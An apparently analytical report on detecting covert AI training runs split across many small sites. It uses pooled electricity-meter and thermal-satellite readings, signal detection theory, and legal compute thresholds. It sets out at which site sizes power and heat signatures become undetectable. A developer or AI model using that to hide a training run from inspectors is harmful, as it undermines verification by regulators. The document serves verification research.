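# Detecting covert large-scale AI training from pooled power and heat readings

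## Splitting a training run across many sites, and how detection is measured

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. The chips draw electricity the whole time, and nearly all of that energy leaves the building as heat, so an inspector can use electricity meters and thermal images to look for an undeclared training run. This works well when the chips are in one very large building, but badly when the developer has spread them over hundreds of small sites, because no single reading then looks unusual. Pooled detection is a statistical method that combines the readings from many sites into one number, which the inspector uses to decide whether a hidden run exists somewhere among them.

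### Why compute rules assume large, visible clusters

AI policy researchers use "compute" to mean the processing power that goes into a model, and "compute governance" to mean rules that attach to it. Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. The chips are expensive, relatively few organizations own large numbers of them, and until recently a developer had to put them all in one place, because chips training a model together need very fast links to exchange data constantly. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call these single-site clusters an attractive lever for governance because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. They put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts (about what 80,000 households use), which is large enough that the utility supplying it knows about it.

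Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate the difficulty by size in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They say it is unclear how hard it would be to find 1,000 chips, and they expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. These are informed guesses, because nobody has run such a search.

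*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, gives a more cautious assessment of the 10,000-chip case. According to the survey, such a cluster draws about 10 megawatts, which a utility can see, but between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that, and the size of the load does not show which of them do AI work. The two judgments are compatible, because governments could check a thousand or so buildings one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, not counting other kinds of business, and checking all of them would take much more work.

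Compute rules rest on two assumptions, according to *The Closing Window* (2026): advanced models require large, monitored clusters, and models small enough to escape the rules are harmless. Training across many sites puts the first assumption in doubt, and power and heat readings have no bearing on the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats physical detectability as the foundation of the whole approach and warns that it could erode within a decade if multi-site training keeps scaling up.

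### The legal thresholds

Legislators write these rules in terms of FLOP (floating-point operations), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs when it trains a model. FLOP measures work done, much as kilowatt-hours measure energy. A legal threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies.

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, and can change it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in MLex in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July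 2026 still uses 10^25.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

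Both laws count the total computation used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose adds a threshold for the size of chip clusters. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require governments to declare and register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format.

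Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the limit because a cluster that small is slow. Running at half its peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, it would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24, and 20 years to reach the EU figure. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect the limit to be hard to enforce and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

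### Split runs and compute structuring

The calculation behind the 16-chip limit assumes that each small cluster works alone. In a split run, a developer divides one training run among many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically merge their copies. Conventional methods merge after every small step, so they need fast links. Newer methods let the copies train apart for longer, and Kryś and colleagues report that this cuts traffic between sites by a factor of up to 500. Ordinary internet connections may then be enough, though the merging may leave a common rhythm in the sites' power readings.

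Splitting a training run across sites is a legitimate technique. Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center, and startups have trained models with around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on chips on different continents. Large companies split runs because several medium-sized electricity supplies are easier to obtain than one enormous one. Inspectors are concerned about covert sites, which are undeclared locations that hold some of the chips used in a split run.

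Dividing a training run to stay under a limit is called compute structuring, a term from banking. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026) draw the same comparison in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that appeared soon after the veto of an earlier California bill, had already argued that when a threshold applies to each facility, people can see exactly how to avoid it.

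A bank can add up a customer's deposits because each one carries a name, which an inspector's power readings lack. For AI, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies know their customers, record how much computing each one uses, and share reports about large jobs. Under those assumptions, they judge detection probably feasible. Their method covers rented chips in commercial data centers. A developer who owns the chips and houses them privately leaves no such records, and an electricity meter measures a building's power use but can't show what the power is for or which other buildings belong to the same project.

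Splitting a run across sites does not make it legal, because the EU and California totals apply to the whole model and the draft treaty already treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster. MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the difficulty is enforcement, and proposes capping the memory of an unregistered cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the cap would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might talk, but also a smaller load behind each meter, so the cap can help investigators who rely on witnesses while making detection harder for those who rely on power readings.

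### The example run

The comparison here between one large site and many small ones is based on an example run of 10,000 H100s working for 90 days at 40% utilization, meaning that the chips deliver 40% of their peak speed as useful training. The resulting figures are original calculations. The assumed utilization and length are both moderate, since Scher and colleagues call 50% utilization realistic but optimistic, and Seferis and Fist give about 100 days as the typical length of a large run.

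At 40 percent of 989 trillion operations per second, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second, and ten thousand chips perform 3.96 × 10^18. Over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would exceed the draft treaty's ban threshold after three days and the EU figure on day 30. It would end at less than a third of the California figure, which the same chips would need about 293 days to reach.

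An H100 draws roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts (kW) once its share of the server is included. The example uses the lower value, so the whole run draws 10 megawatts and consumes 21,600 megawatt-hours over the 90 days. The developer could arrange the same chips in several ways:

| Number of sites | H100s per site | Power per site | Training compute per site in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 kW | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
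| 100 | 100 | 100 kW | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 500 | 20 | 20 kW | 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 625 | 16 | 16 kW | 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last row is there because a site with 20 chips would still be over the draft treaty's limit of 16. The 500-site version is easier to calculate with, and the difference of 4 kW per site changes little.

The table leaves out the training progress lost by splitting a run. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and merging them recovers only part of that progress. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and estimated that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as on a single cluster, while maintaining that sites below the monitoring limit would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". A real split run would need more chips or more time than the example, and would draw more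 power in total. Because the example holds total power at 10 megawatts, it somewhat overstates the difficulty of the inspector's task.

The claim that a split training run is undetectable is convincing if the inspector only compares each site with a fixed limit. Whether it also holds when the inspector pools readings across sites depends on how much information a weak reading contains, which can be measured with a standard method.

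### Signal detection with one noisy meter

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the mid-twentieth century to help radar operators decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or noise. The theory also applies to deciding whether a change in electricity meter readings is a covert training run or noise.

The inspector predicts a business customer's average power draw for a given day from the customer's past use, the weather and the type of business. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. On days when there is nothing to find, the residuals scatter around zero, and a chart of many such days has roughly the shape of a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. It is 20 kW in this example, so the reading falls within 20 kW of the prediction on about two days in three.

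Suppose a covert site with 20 H100s starts up on the premises and runs around the clock. The prediction doesn't include its power use, so every residual rises by 20 kW. The residuals then form a second bell curve of the same width, centered on 20 kW instead of zero. The two curves overlap heavily, so a residual of 25 kW could easily come from either.

The inspector has to draw a line somewhere, and this line is the alarm threshold: a reading above it leads to a flag. (It has no connection with the legal threshold, which concerns the developer's obligations.) Two numbers describe how well a given line performs. The hit rate is the share of days with a covert load on which the reading crosses the line; the remaining days are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary days on which the reading crosses it anyway. If t is the alarm threshold, s the shift that the covert load causes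 and σ the standard deviation, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t/σ)

hit rate = 1 − Φ((t − s)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Detectability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is s/σ, the shift divided by the ordinary spread. It measures how far apart the two curves are relative to their width. Behind this meter, ten chips give a d′ of 0.5, twenty give 1, and a hundred give 5. The next table, also an original calculation, shows how moving the alarm threshold affects the result in each case.

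| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, 10 kW load (d′ = 0.5) | Hit rate, 20 kW load (d′ = 1) | Hit rate, 100 kW load (d′ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 50% | 69% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 20 kW | 16% | 31% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 40 kW | 2.3% | 6.7% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 60 kW | 0.13% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

With a 20 kW load and the line at 20 kW, the inspector flags the customer on half of the days when the chips are running, but would also flag an innocent customer on 16% of days, or about 58 times a year. Raising the line to 60 kW reduces the false alarms to roughly one every two years, but also reduces the hit rate to 2.3%. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a larger d′.

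At a d′ of 0.5, the reading is close to useless. If the inspector treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best line is halfway between the two curves, at 5 kW, and gives the right verdict on 60% of days, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the inspector can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of days, the hit rate falls to 3.4%. At a d′ of 5, a line at 50 kW has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% each, so a single day's reading is nearly enough to tell whether that customer is running the covert load.

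d′ is the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation, so it rises if the shift grows or the standard deviation falls. The developer determines the shift by choosing how many chips to put at one site. The inspector can reduce the standard deviation with a better prediction. Cutting it from 20 kW to 10 kW would double d′ without any change at the site. The same applies to a thermal image, with degrees in place of kilowatts.

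These percentages assume that electricity use follows a bell curve. Real electricity use has more extreme days than a bell curve would, because machines break down and businesses take on unexpected orders. The lowest false-alarm rates in the table are therefore the least reliable, since they are calculated from the far edge of the curve.

### The assumed region

An inspector does not know in advance which meter to watch, so the calculations for pooled readings use a hypothetical region with one million non-household electricity customers. Each customer's daily residual has a standard deviation of 20 kW, the same as the single meter above. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real region, the standard deviation would range from well under a kilowatt for a small shop to several megawatts for a steel mill.

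The 100-site version of the example run occupies one in 10,000 customers in this region, and each site has a d′ of 5 on any given day. The 500-site version occupies one in 2,000 customers, and each site has a d′ of 1. Sites of 16 chips, just inside the draft treaty's limit, have a d′ of 0.8.

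## What power and heat readings show at a single site

### Meters, feeders, substations and the national balance

An inspector can measure a covert site's electricity use at several points between the building and the power station. The closest to the building is the customer's own meter. Modern meters log energy use every 15 to 60 minutes with an error of about 1%, which is 2 kW for a business drawing 200 kW. The 20 kW spread assumed for the region's meters therefore comes almost entirely from errors in predicting customers' use, such as when a bakery unexpectedly adds a night shift.

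The next point is the feeder, the medium-voltage line that carries a few megawatts from a substation to the customers along several streets. A substation typically supplies around ten feeders. The national balance is at the top. Grid operators calculate it by adding imports to the output of the country's power stations and subtracting exports. It equals what customers use plus what the wires lose as heat.

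The percentage error in predicted load shrinks at each higher level of the grid, because one customer's unexpected rise partly cancels another's fall, but the error in kilowatts grows. The next table is an original calculation of d′ at each level. It assumes an inspector can predict the daily average load to within 3% on a 5-megawatt feeder, 2% at a 50-megawatt substation and 1% for the whole United States, where the average load is about 490,000 megawatts.

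| Level | Assumed spread of residuals | d′ of a 20 kW site | d′ of a 100 kW site | d′ of a single 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meter | 20 kW | 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Feeder | 150 kW | 0.13 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Substation | 1,000 kW | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 |
| National balance | 4,900,000 kW | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

A single 10-megawatt site stands out at every level up to the substation. It would also exceed the capacity of many feeders, so the utility would probably have had to build a new connection for it. A 100-kilowatt site stands out only at its own meter. Its signal is weak on the feeder and lost at the substation.

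A utility can also compare the energy that enters a feeder with the sum of the customers' meters. The gap consists of wire losses and any power that someone takes without metering it, so the comparison helps detect theft. It doesn't help detect a covert site that pays for its power, because the site's use appears on both sides.

### The example run in the national total

The national balance includes every site of a split run, so dividing the run makes no difference, but the run is far too small to notice. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) forecasts that US data centers will use nearly 260 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2026, equal to 4% to 6% of national consumption. That implies a national total of 4,300 to 6,500 TWh, and the lower end is close to what the country actually uses in a year. At 4,300 TWh a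 year, the United States consumes about 1,060 TWh in 90 days, and the example run's 0.0216 TWh is one part in 49,000 of that.

By a common rule of thumb, the US grid loses about 5% of its electricity in the wires. Over the same 90 days, that would be about 53 TWh, or roughly 2,450 times what the run consumes. Grid operators estimate much of this loss instead of measuring it. If they estimated 5.1% when the true loss was 5.0%, the error would be about 490 megawatts, enough to power 49 such runs.

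Growth in lawful data centers makes the total even harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity today and will use 9% to 17% by 2030. Even at 9%, data centers would add about 15 megawatts of average load every day until then, if total US consumption stays the same. At that rate, new declared demand would equal the example run's power draw about every 16 hours.

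### The flat load of computing, and who else has one

The size of a load says little about its purpose, but its shape over the day says somewhat more. Most businesses use much more power when they are open than when they are closed. Chips in a training run work at three in the morning as hard as they do at noon, so their load is nearly flat. (Over seconds it can swing sharply with the steps of the training, but a meter that logs every 15 minutes averages the swings out.)

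Suppose an office draws 100 kW for ten hours a day and 30 kW for the other fourteen. A covert load of 20 kW raises the daytime reading by 20% and the nighttime reading by 67%. Nighttime use is also easier to predict because few people are in the building. If the spread of the night residuals were 8 kW instead of 20, the same load would give a d′ of 2.5 at night. A whole-day spread of 20 kW is therefore a cautious assumption for businesses that close in the evening, but an inspector would not have this nighttime advantage at a factory with a night shift.

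Cooling makes the load larger and less constant than the example assumes. The example run's 1 kW per chip covers the servers but not the equipment that cools them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts total power at AI data centers 20% to 50% above the power of the computing equipment. At that rate, a site whose servers draw 20 kW would add 24 to 30 kW to the metered load, and more on a hot afternoon than on a cold night. The larger increase helps the inspector slightly.

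Idle time also makes power draw uneven. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, and says that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Those figures describe whole data centers, which may serve many users. Chips working on one long training run should be busier, but an inspector who looked only for perfectly constant power draw would miss real training sites.

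Many other customers have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey *How to Catch a GPU* lists cryptocurrency mines, heavily refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop, such as smelters, chip plants and paper mills. Large hospitals and university campuses also draw a lot of power around the clock. US energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An inspector who looks for flat loads will find these other customers first.

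### How detectability falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, published the most direct treatment of site size in July 2026. They took facilities of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents and asked what would distinguish each from an ordinary building. Their evidence on power and on cooling equipment looks like this:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Facilities with a similar load | Cooling equipment | How common the equipment is |
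|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus large mines and factories | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Towers on 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Central chillers on 3% of US commercial buildings, with 19% of floor space |
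| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above this size, plus mid-size businesses | Packaged units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units on 43% of US commercial buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The data center counts are estimates from 2023 of how many sites exceed each size. The middle row gives only a range, bounded by the counts in the other two rows. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the count of sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low because it misses some company-owned sites and some in China.

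The type of cooling equipment a site uses depends on its size. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment usually found at much larger buildings. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. Such equipment makes economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site has chillers like a hotel's, and a 100 kW site fits inside a 12-meter container, with condensers like those of any air-conditioned shop. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but that detection gets sharply worse below that size.

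One estimate is that millions of mid-size US businesses with refrigeration, telephone equipment or round-the-clock operations have loads similar to a 100 kW site. That number is too high if it refers to customers with a constant 100 kW load, because two million of them would use about 1,750 TWh a year. That is two-fifths of all US electricity and more than the entire commercial sector consumes. The estimate relies on a federal survey that counts buildings by size, not by how much power they draw at night. The number of businesses that closely match a constant 100 kW load must be far smaller, though it could still be in the hundreds of thousands.

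The 10-megawatt figure rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that uses visible features to tell data centers from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They don't state how many larger ones it recognized, or how often it mistook another building for a data center.

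Four cases are too few to establish how large a data center must be to be detected. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret without the number of sites. If there were ten, a classifier with a true detection rate of only 74% would identify them all about one time in twenty. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single open analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller facilities.

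The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about visual searches, even for very large sites. Its study, by a trained imagery analyst, concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The Federation doubts that anyone can reliably find even these without knowing roughly where to look, because many of the buildings are too generic. Recognizing a data center in a picture chosen in advance is easier than searching a country full of warehouses, which may explain some of the disagreement. According to the study, satellite pictures are also better for following construction than operation, because little changes outside a finished building except the cars in the parking lot.

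None of this sets a minimum size for the loads a meter can detect, because an inspector who has a customer's history can compare its current use with its past use. A new load of 100 kW stands out in that comparison, even if many supermarkets draw the same amount. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring weakens in the same way as satellite imagery, but they are comparing the size and flatness of a load with those of other customers.

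That advantage depends on having a reliable history. If the chips were already running when the record began, the prediction includes them and the residual stays near zero. Searches based on meters are weakest when a customer or tenant is new, because the inspector has no record and must estimate power use from floor area and type of business. If that estimate has a spread of 100 kW, the d′ of a 20 kW site drops from 1 to 0.2.

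### Heat in a satellite image

A site that draws 100 kW gives off about 100 kW of heat, because its chips turn electricity into heat and the signals that leave by cable carry almost no energy. Most of this heat leaves in moving air. Researchers at Arizona State University found that air-cooled condensers blow out air about 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surroundings, and that the plumes drift over neighboring areas (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). The heat from one data center can exceed that from 40,000 households. Thermal satellites are poorly suited to detecting these plumes because they measure infrared light from the ground and roofs at wavelengths where air is nearly transparent. Warm air shows up mainly where it heats a solid surface. Cooling towers weaken the signal further because they remove much of the heat by evaporating water.

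The image's pixel size sets a second limit. *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026) gives a thermal resolution of 100 meters for the US government's Landsat 8 and 9 satellites, and 70 meters for ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station. A 100-meter pixel covers 10,000 square meters and records a single average temperature. Spread over that area, 10 megawatts of heat adds 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as the midday sun. A 100 kW site adds 10 watts per square meter, and a 20 kW site adds 2.

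The next table converts these figures to temperatures, assuming that an outdoor surface loses about 20 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. The real value is lower in still air and higher in wind. The table gives a ceiling, which assumes all the heat passes through roofs and ground, and a more realistic value, which assumes only a tenth does and the air carries the rest away. Both are original calculations, and the one-tenth share is a guess.

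| Heat in one 100 m pixel | Added heat | Warming if all of it heats surfaces | Warming if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 W/m² | 50 °C | 5 °C |
| 100 kW | 10 W/m² | 0.5 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 20 kW | 2 W/m² | 0.1 °C | 0.01 °C |

Landsat's sensors can detect differences of around 0.1 °C between pixels, but the error in surface temperature is nearer to 1 or 2 °C after atmospheric correction. Even in the most favorable case, a 20 kW site is at the edge of what the sensors can detect. A 100 kW site might be detectable, but much larger temperature differences unrelated to computing could hide it. Shi, Barber and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring changes in Landsat thermal features in urban and non-urban interfaces* that Wuhan was on average 3.4 °C warmer than the land around it, and Brasília 3.3 °C warmer. Under a summer sun, a dark roof and a white one on the same street can differ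 by far more.

A recent dispute shows how easily an analyst can mistake one kind of warming for another. Fortune (2026) reported a University of Cambridge-led study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that land around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by an average of about 2 °C, with effects detectable up to 10 kilometers away. The blogger Andy Masley disputes the study, attributing the warming to the new buildings' surfaces rather than to waste heat. A simple calculation supports his view, at least for the longer distances. Spread over a circle with a 10-kilometer radius, or 314 square kilometers, the heat from a 100-megawatt data center adds 0.3 watts per square meter. At 20 watts per square meter per degree, that would warm the land by less than 0.02 °C.

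Roofs and parking lots are warmer than the fields they replace, even when the chips are off. A temperature difference between images taken before and after construction therefore mostly reflects the construction. The useful comparison is between images of the finished building taken before and after the suspected start of the training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that working data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because their chips and cooling never stop. It rates infrared detection as highly feasible within a year. This seems right for a large data center whose equipment fills several pixels. At a small site, the sun still heats the rest of the pixel every morning, so the equipment barely changes the daily range. Night images are more promising because they exclude direct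 sunlight, the largest source of variation. But each Landsat satellite passes over a site only every 16 days, or five or six times during a 90-day run. Most of those passes happen in daylight, and clouds spoil some of them.

### Sharper thermal images

Smaller pixels dilute the heat much less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A pixel of that size covers about 12 square meters, roughly one eight-hundredth of a Landsat pixel. If the 20 kW from a small site left through equipment that filled one pixel, it would add about 1,600 watts per square meter. That is more heat per square meter than 10 megawatts would add across a Landsat pixel. Only part of it would warm the equipment's surface, but a running condenser would probably stand out from the roof around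 it.

SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where it says the heat pattern shows which transformers and cooling units are under load. These are a vendor's claims to investors about large, publicly known sites. SatVu also advertises monitoring regardless of weather, which can't be literally true because clouds block thermal infrared.

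For now, SatVu's images are more useful for checking an address that other evidence has already picked out than for finding an unknown site. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing a region of 100,000 square kilometers once would take 6,250 images. The company hopes to have enough satellites to pass over a location up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK, but it doesn't yet. The images would also show many warm condensers, because restaurants, clinics and supermarkets have them too. High resolution solves the dilution problem but doesn't show what the equipment is cooling.

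### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts can also estimate heat without measuring temperatures, by counting the machines that remove it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that large data centers can be found mainly because their massive chillers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate power from such equipment.

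Analysts first identify the type of cooling in a high-resolution image and count the units and their fans. They then estimate each unit's likely capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Multiplying by the number of units gives the heat that the whole site can remove. Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so they divide by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment alone. To get the power of the whole facility, they multiply this by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for others.

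At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow listed in a permit. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half of the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice, and Epoch AI says that 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as impossible for a building of that size. The method doesn't currently work on the standard Amazon data center, which has no obvious fans outside.

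For an inspector, the main drawback of counting cooling equipment in overhead images is that it shows a site's capacity, not its use. A chiller looks the same from above whether the chips are training a model or switched off. Epoch AI partly addresses this by sometimes using thermal images from drones to find out when a site is operating. A customer meter measures use with an error of about 1%, so counting fans adds no precision when an inspector has the meter's readings.

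Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier version, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, contained facilities housing about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. The rise shows that public sources can reveal a lot about large sites. The database contains little information about small ones because Epoch AI mostly prioritizes sites with the most computing capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of capacity. Each site in the 500-site version of the example run is 5,000 times smaller than that threshold.

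### How much heat adds to a power reading

Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual and power evidence as independent, so combining them narrows the list of suspects more than either could alone. They argue that a facility may attract attention even if only one kind of evidence is unusual, as when an ordinary-looking building uses an unusual amount of power.

Power and visual tests make some errors independently and share others. Clouds can obscure an image without affecting a meter, and an unexpected factory order can change power use without adding a cooling tower. But a cold store refrigerates constantly, so it has both a flat load and large cooling machinery, and will probably look suspicious on both tests. Suppose each test wrongly flags 1% of the region's million customers. About 100 innocent customers would fail both tests if the mistakes were unrelated, and up to 10,000 would if the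 same businesses caused both sets of mistakes. The real number would lie somewhere in between, and nobody has published a measurement of the overlap.

Thermal readings overlap with power readings more than visual ones do. If a site's electricity is metered, a thermal reading measures the same energy less accurately as it leaves the building as heat. An inspector can't distinguish 100 kW used by chips from 100 kW used by ovens any better with a thermal image than with a meter. Hot weather also disturbs both readings at once, because it warms roofs and makes air conditioners across the region work harder.

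By a rough calculation, a thermal reading adds little at a metered site. When two readings have unrelated errors, their combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. For a 20 kW site with a d′ of 1 at the meter, the most favorable case in the temperature table gives a thermal d′ of 0.05, assuming the spread of Landsat residuals is 2 °C, which is optimistic for a city. The combined d′ is then 1.001. For a 100 kW site, adding the thermal reading raises d′ from 5 to 5.006.

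Heat readings matter more where the inspector has no meter reading. Power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government may refuse, but a satellite can measure heat without permission. Heat readings also matter more at a site that generates its own electricity, because that power never passes through a utility's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such sites to become more common if governments encourage data centers to supply their own power. The pace is hard to predict because construction lags behind announcements. Cleanview, a data company, reports that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months at Project Matador, a planned private power grid in the United States that its developer describes as under construction.

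Generating power on site also produces more heat. A gas turbine or engine turns roughly 35% to 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as heat, so a self-powered 10-megawatt site gives off 25 to 29 megawatts of heat in total, much of it through exhaust stacks. The generating equipment can also be seen from the air. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

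A small site that generates its own power would not appear in meter data, and its heat would be too faint for the satellite to detect. Even with the generator's waste heat included, a 20 kW site would give off only 50 to 57 kW, enough to warm a Landsat pixel by at most 0.3 °C. If all 500 sites in the example training run drew power from the grid, however, each would raise a customer's meter reading by about one standard deviation every day for 90 days.

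## Adding up weak readings across all sites

### The likelihood ratio

A rise of one standard deviation at one meter is weak evidence of a covert load, but an inspector can measure how weak. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a reading if a covert load is present, divided by the probability of the same reading if there is none. A ratio above 1 favors the covert load, and a ratio below 1 favors an ordinary day. When errors follow a bell curve, the ratio depends on the residual x, the shift s that the load would cause and the standard deviation σ:

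likelihood ratio = exp((s·x − s²/2)/σ²)

For a site with 20 H100s, s and σ are both 20 kW. A residual of 10 kW lies halfway between the peaks of the two curves, so its ratio is 1. A residual of 25 kW has a ratio of 2.1, and one of 60 kW has a ratio of 12. At −20 kW the ratio is 0.22, which counts against a covert load. Multiplying the odds before a reading by the ratio gives the odds after it. In the 500-site version of the example run, one customer in 2,000 hosts a covert site, so even a residual of 60 kW raises the odds to about 1 in 165.

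The inspector also needs a rule for which readings to flag. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) provides one. The inspector first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. By what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging every reading whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff then gives the highest hit rate of any test with that false-alarm rate.

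Flagging a particular reading produces some hits and some false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is the number of hits per false alarm. To get the most hits within a fixed limit on false alarms, the inspector should therefore flag the readings with the highest ratios first and continue until the limit is reached.

For a single meter, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives an ordinary alarm threshold in kilowatts, because the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the reading. The lemma becomes useful with many readings, because it also determines how to combine them. To apply it, the inspector must completely specify both possibilities, including the size and location of the covert load.

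### Why independent evidence adds up

Two readings are independent if the error in one gives no information about the error in the other. The probability of seeing both is then the product of their separate probabilities, so their likelihood ratios also multiply. Two residuals of 25 kW, each with a ratio of about 2.1, have a combined ratio of about 4.5.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each reading gets a score, its log-likelihood ratio, and the inspector adds up the scores:

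score = (s·x − s²/2)/σ²

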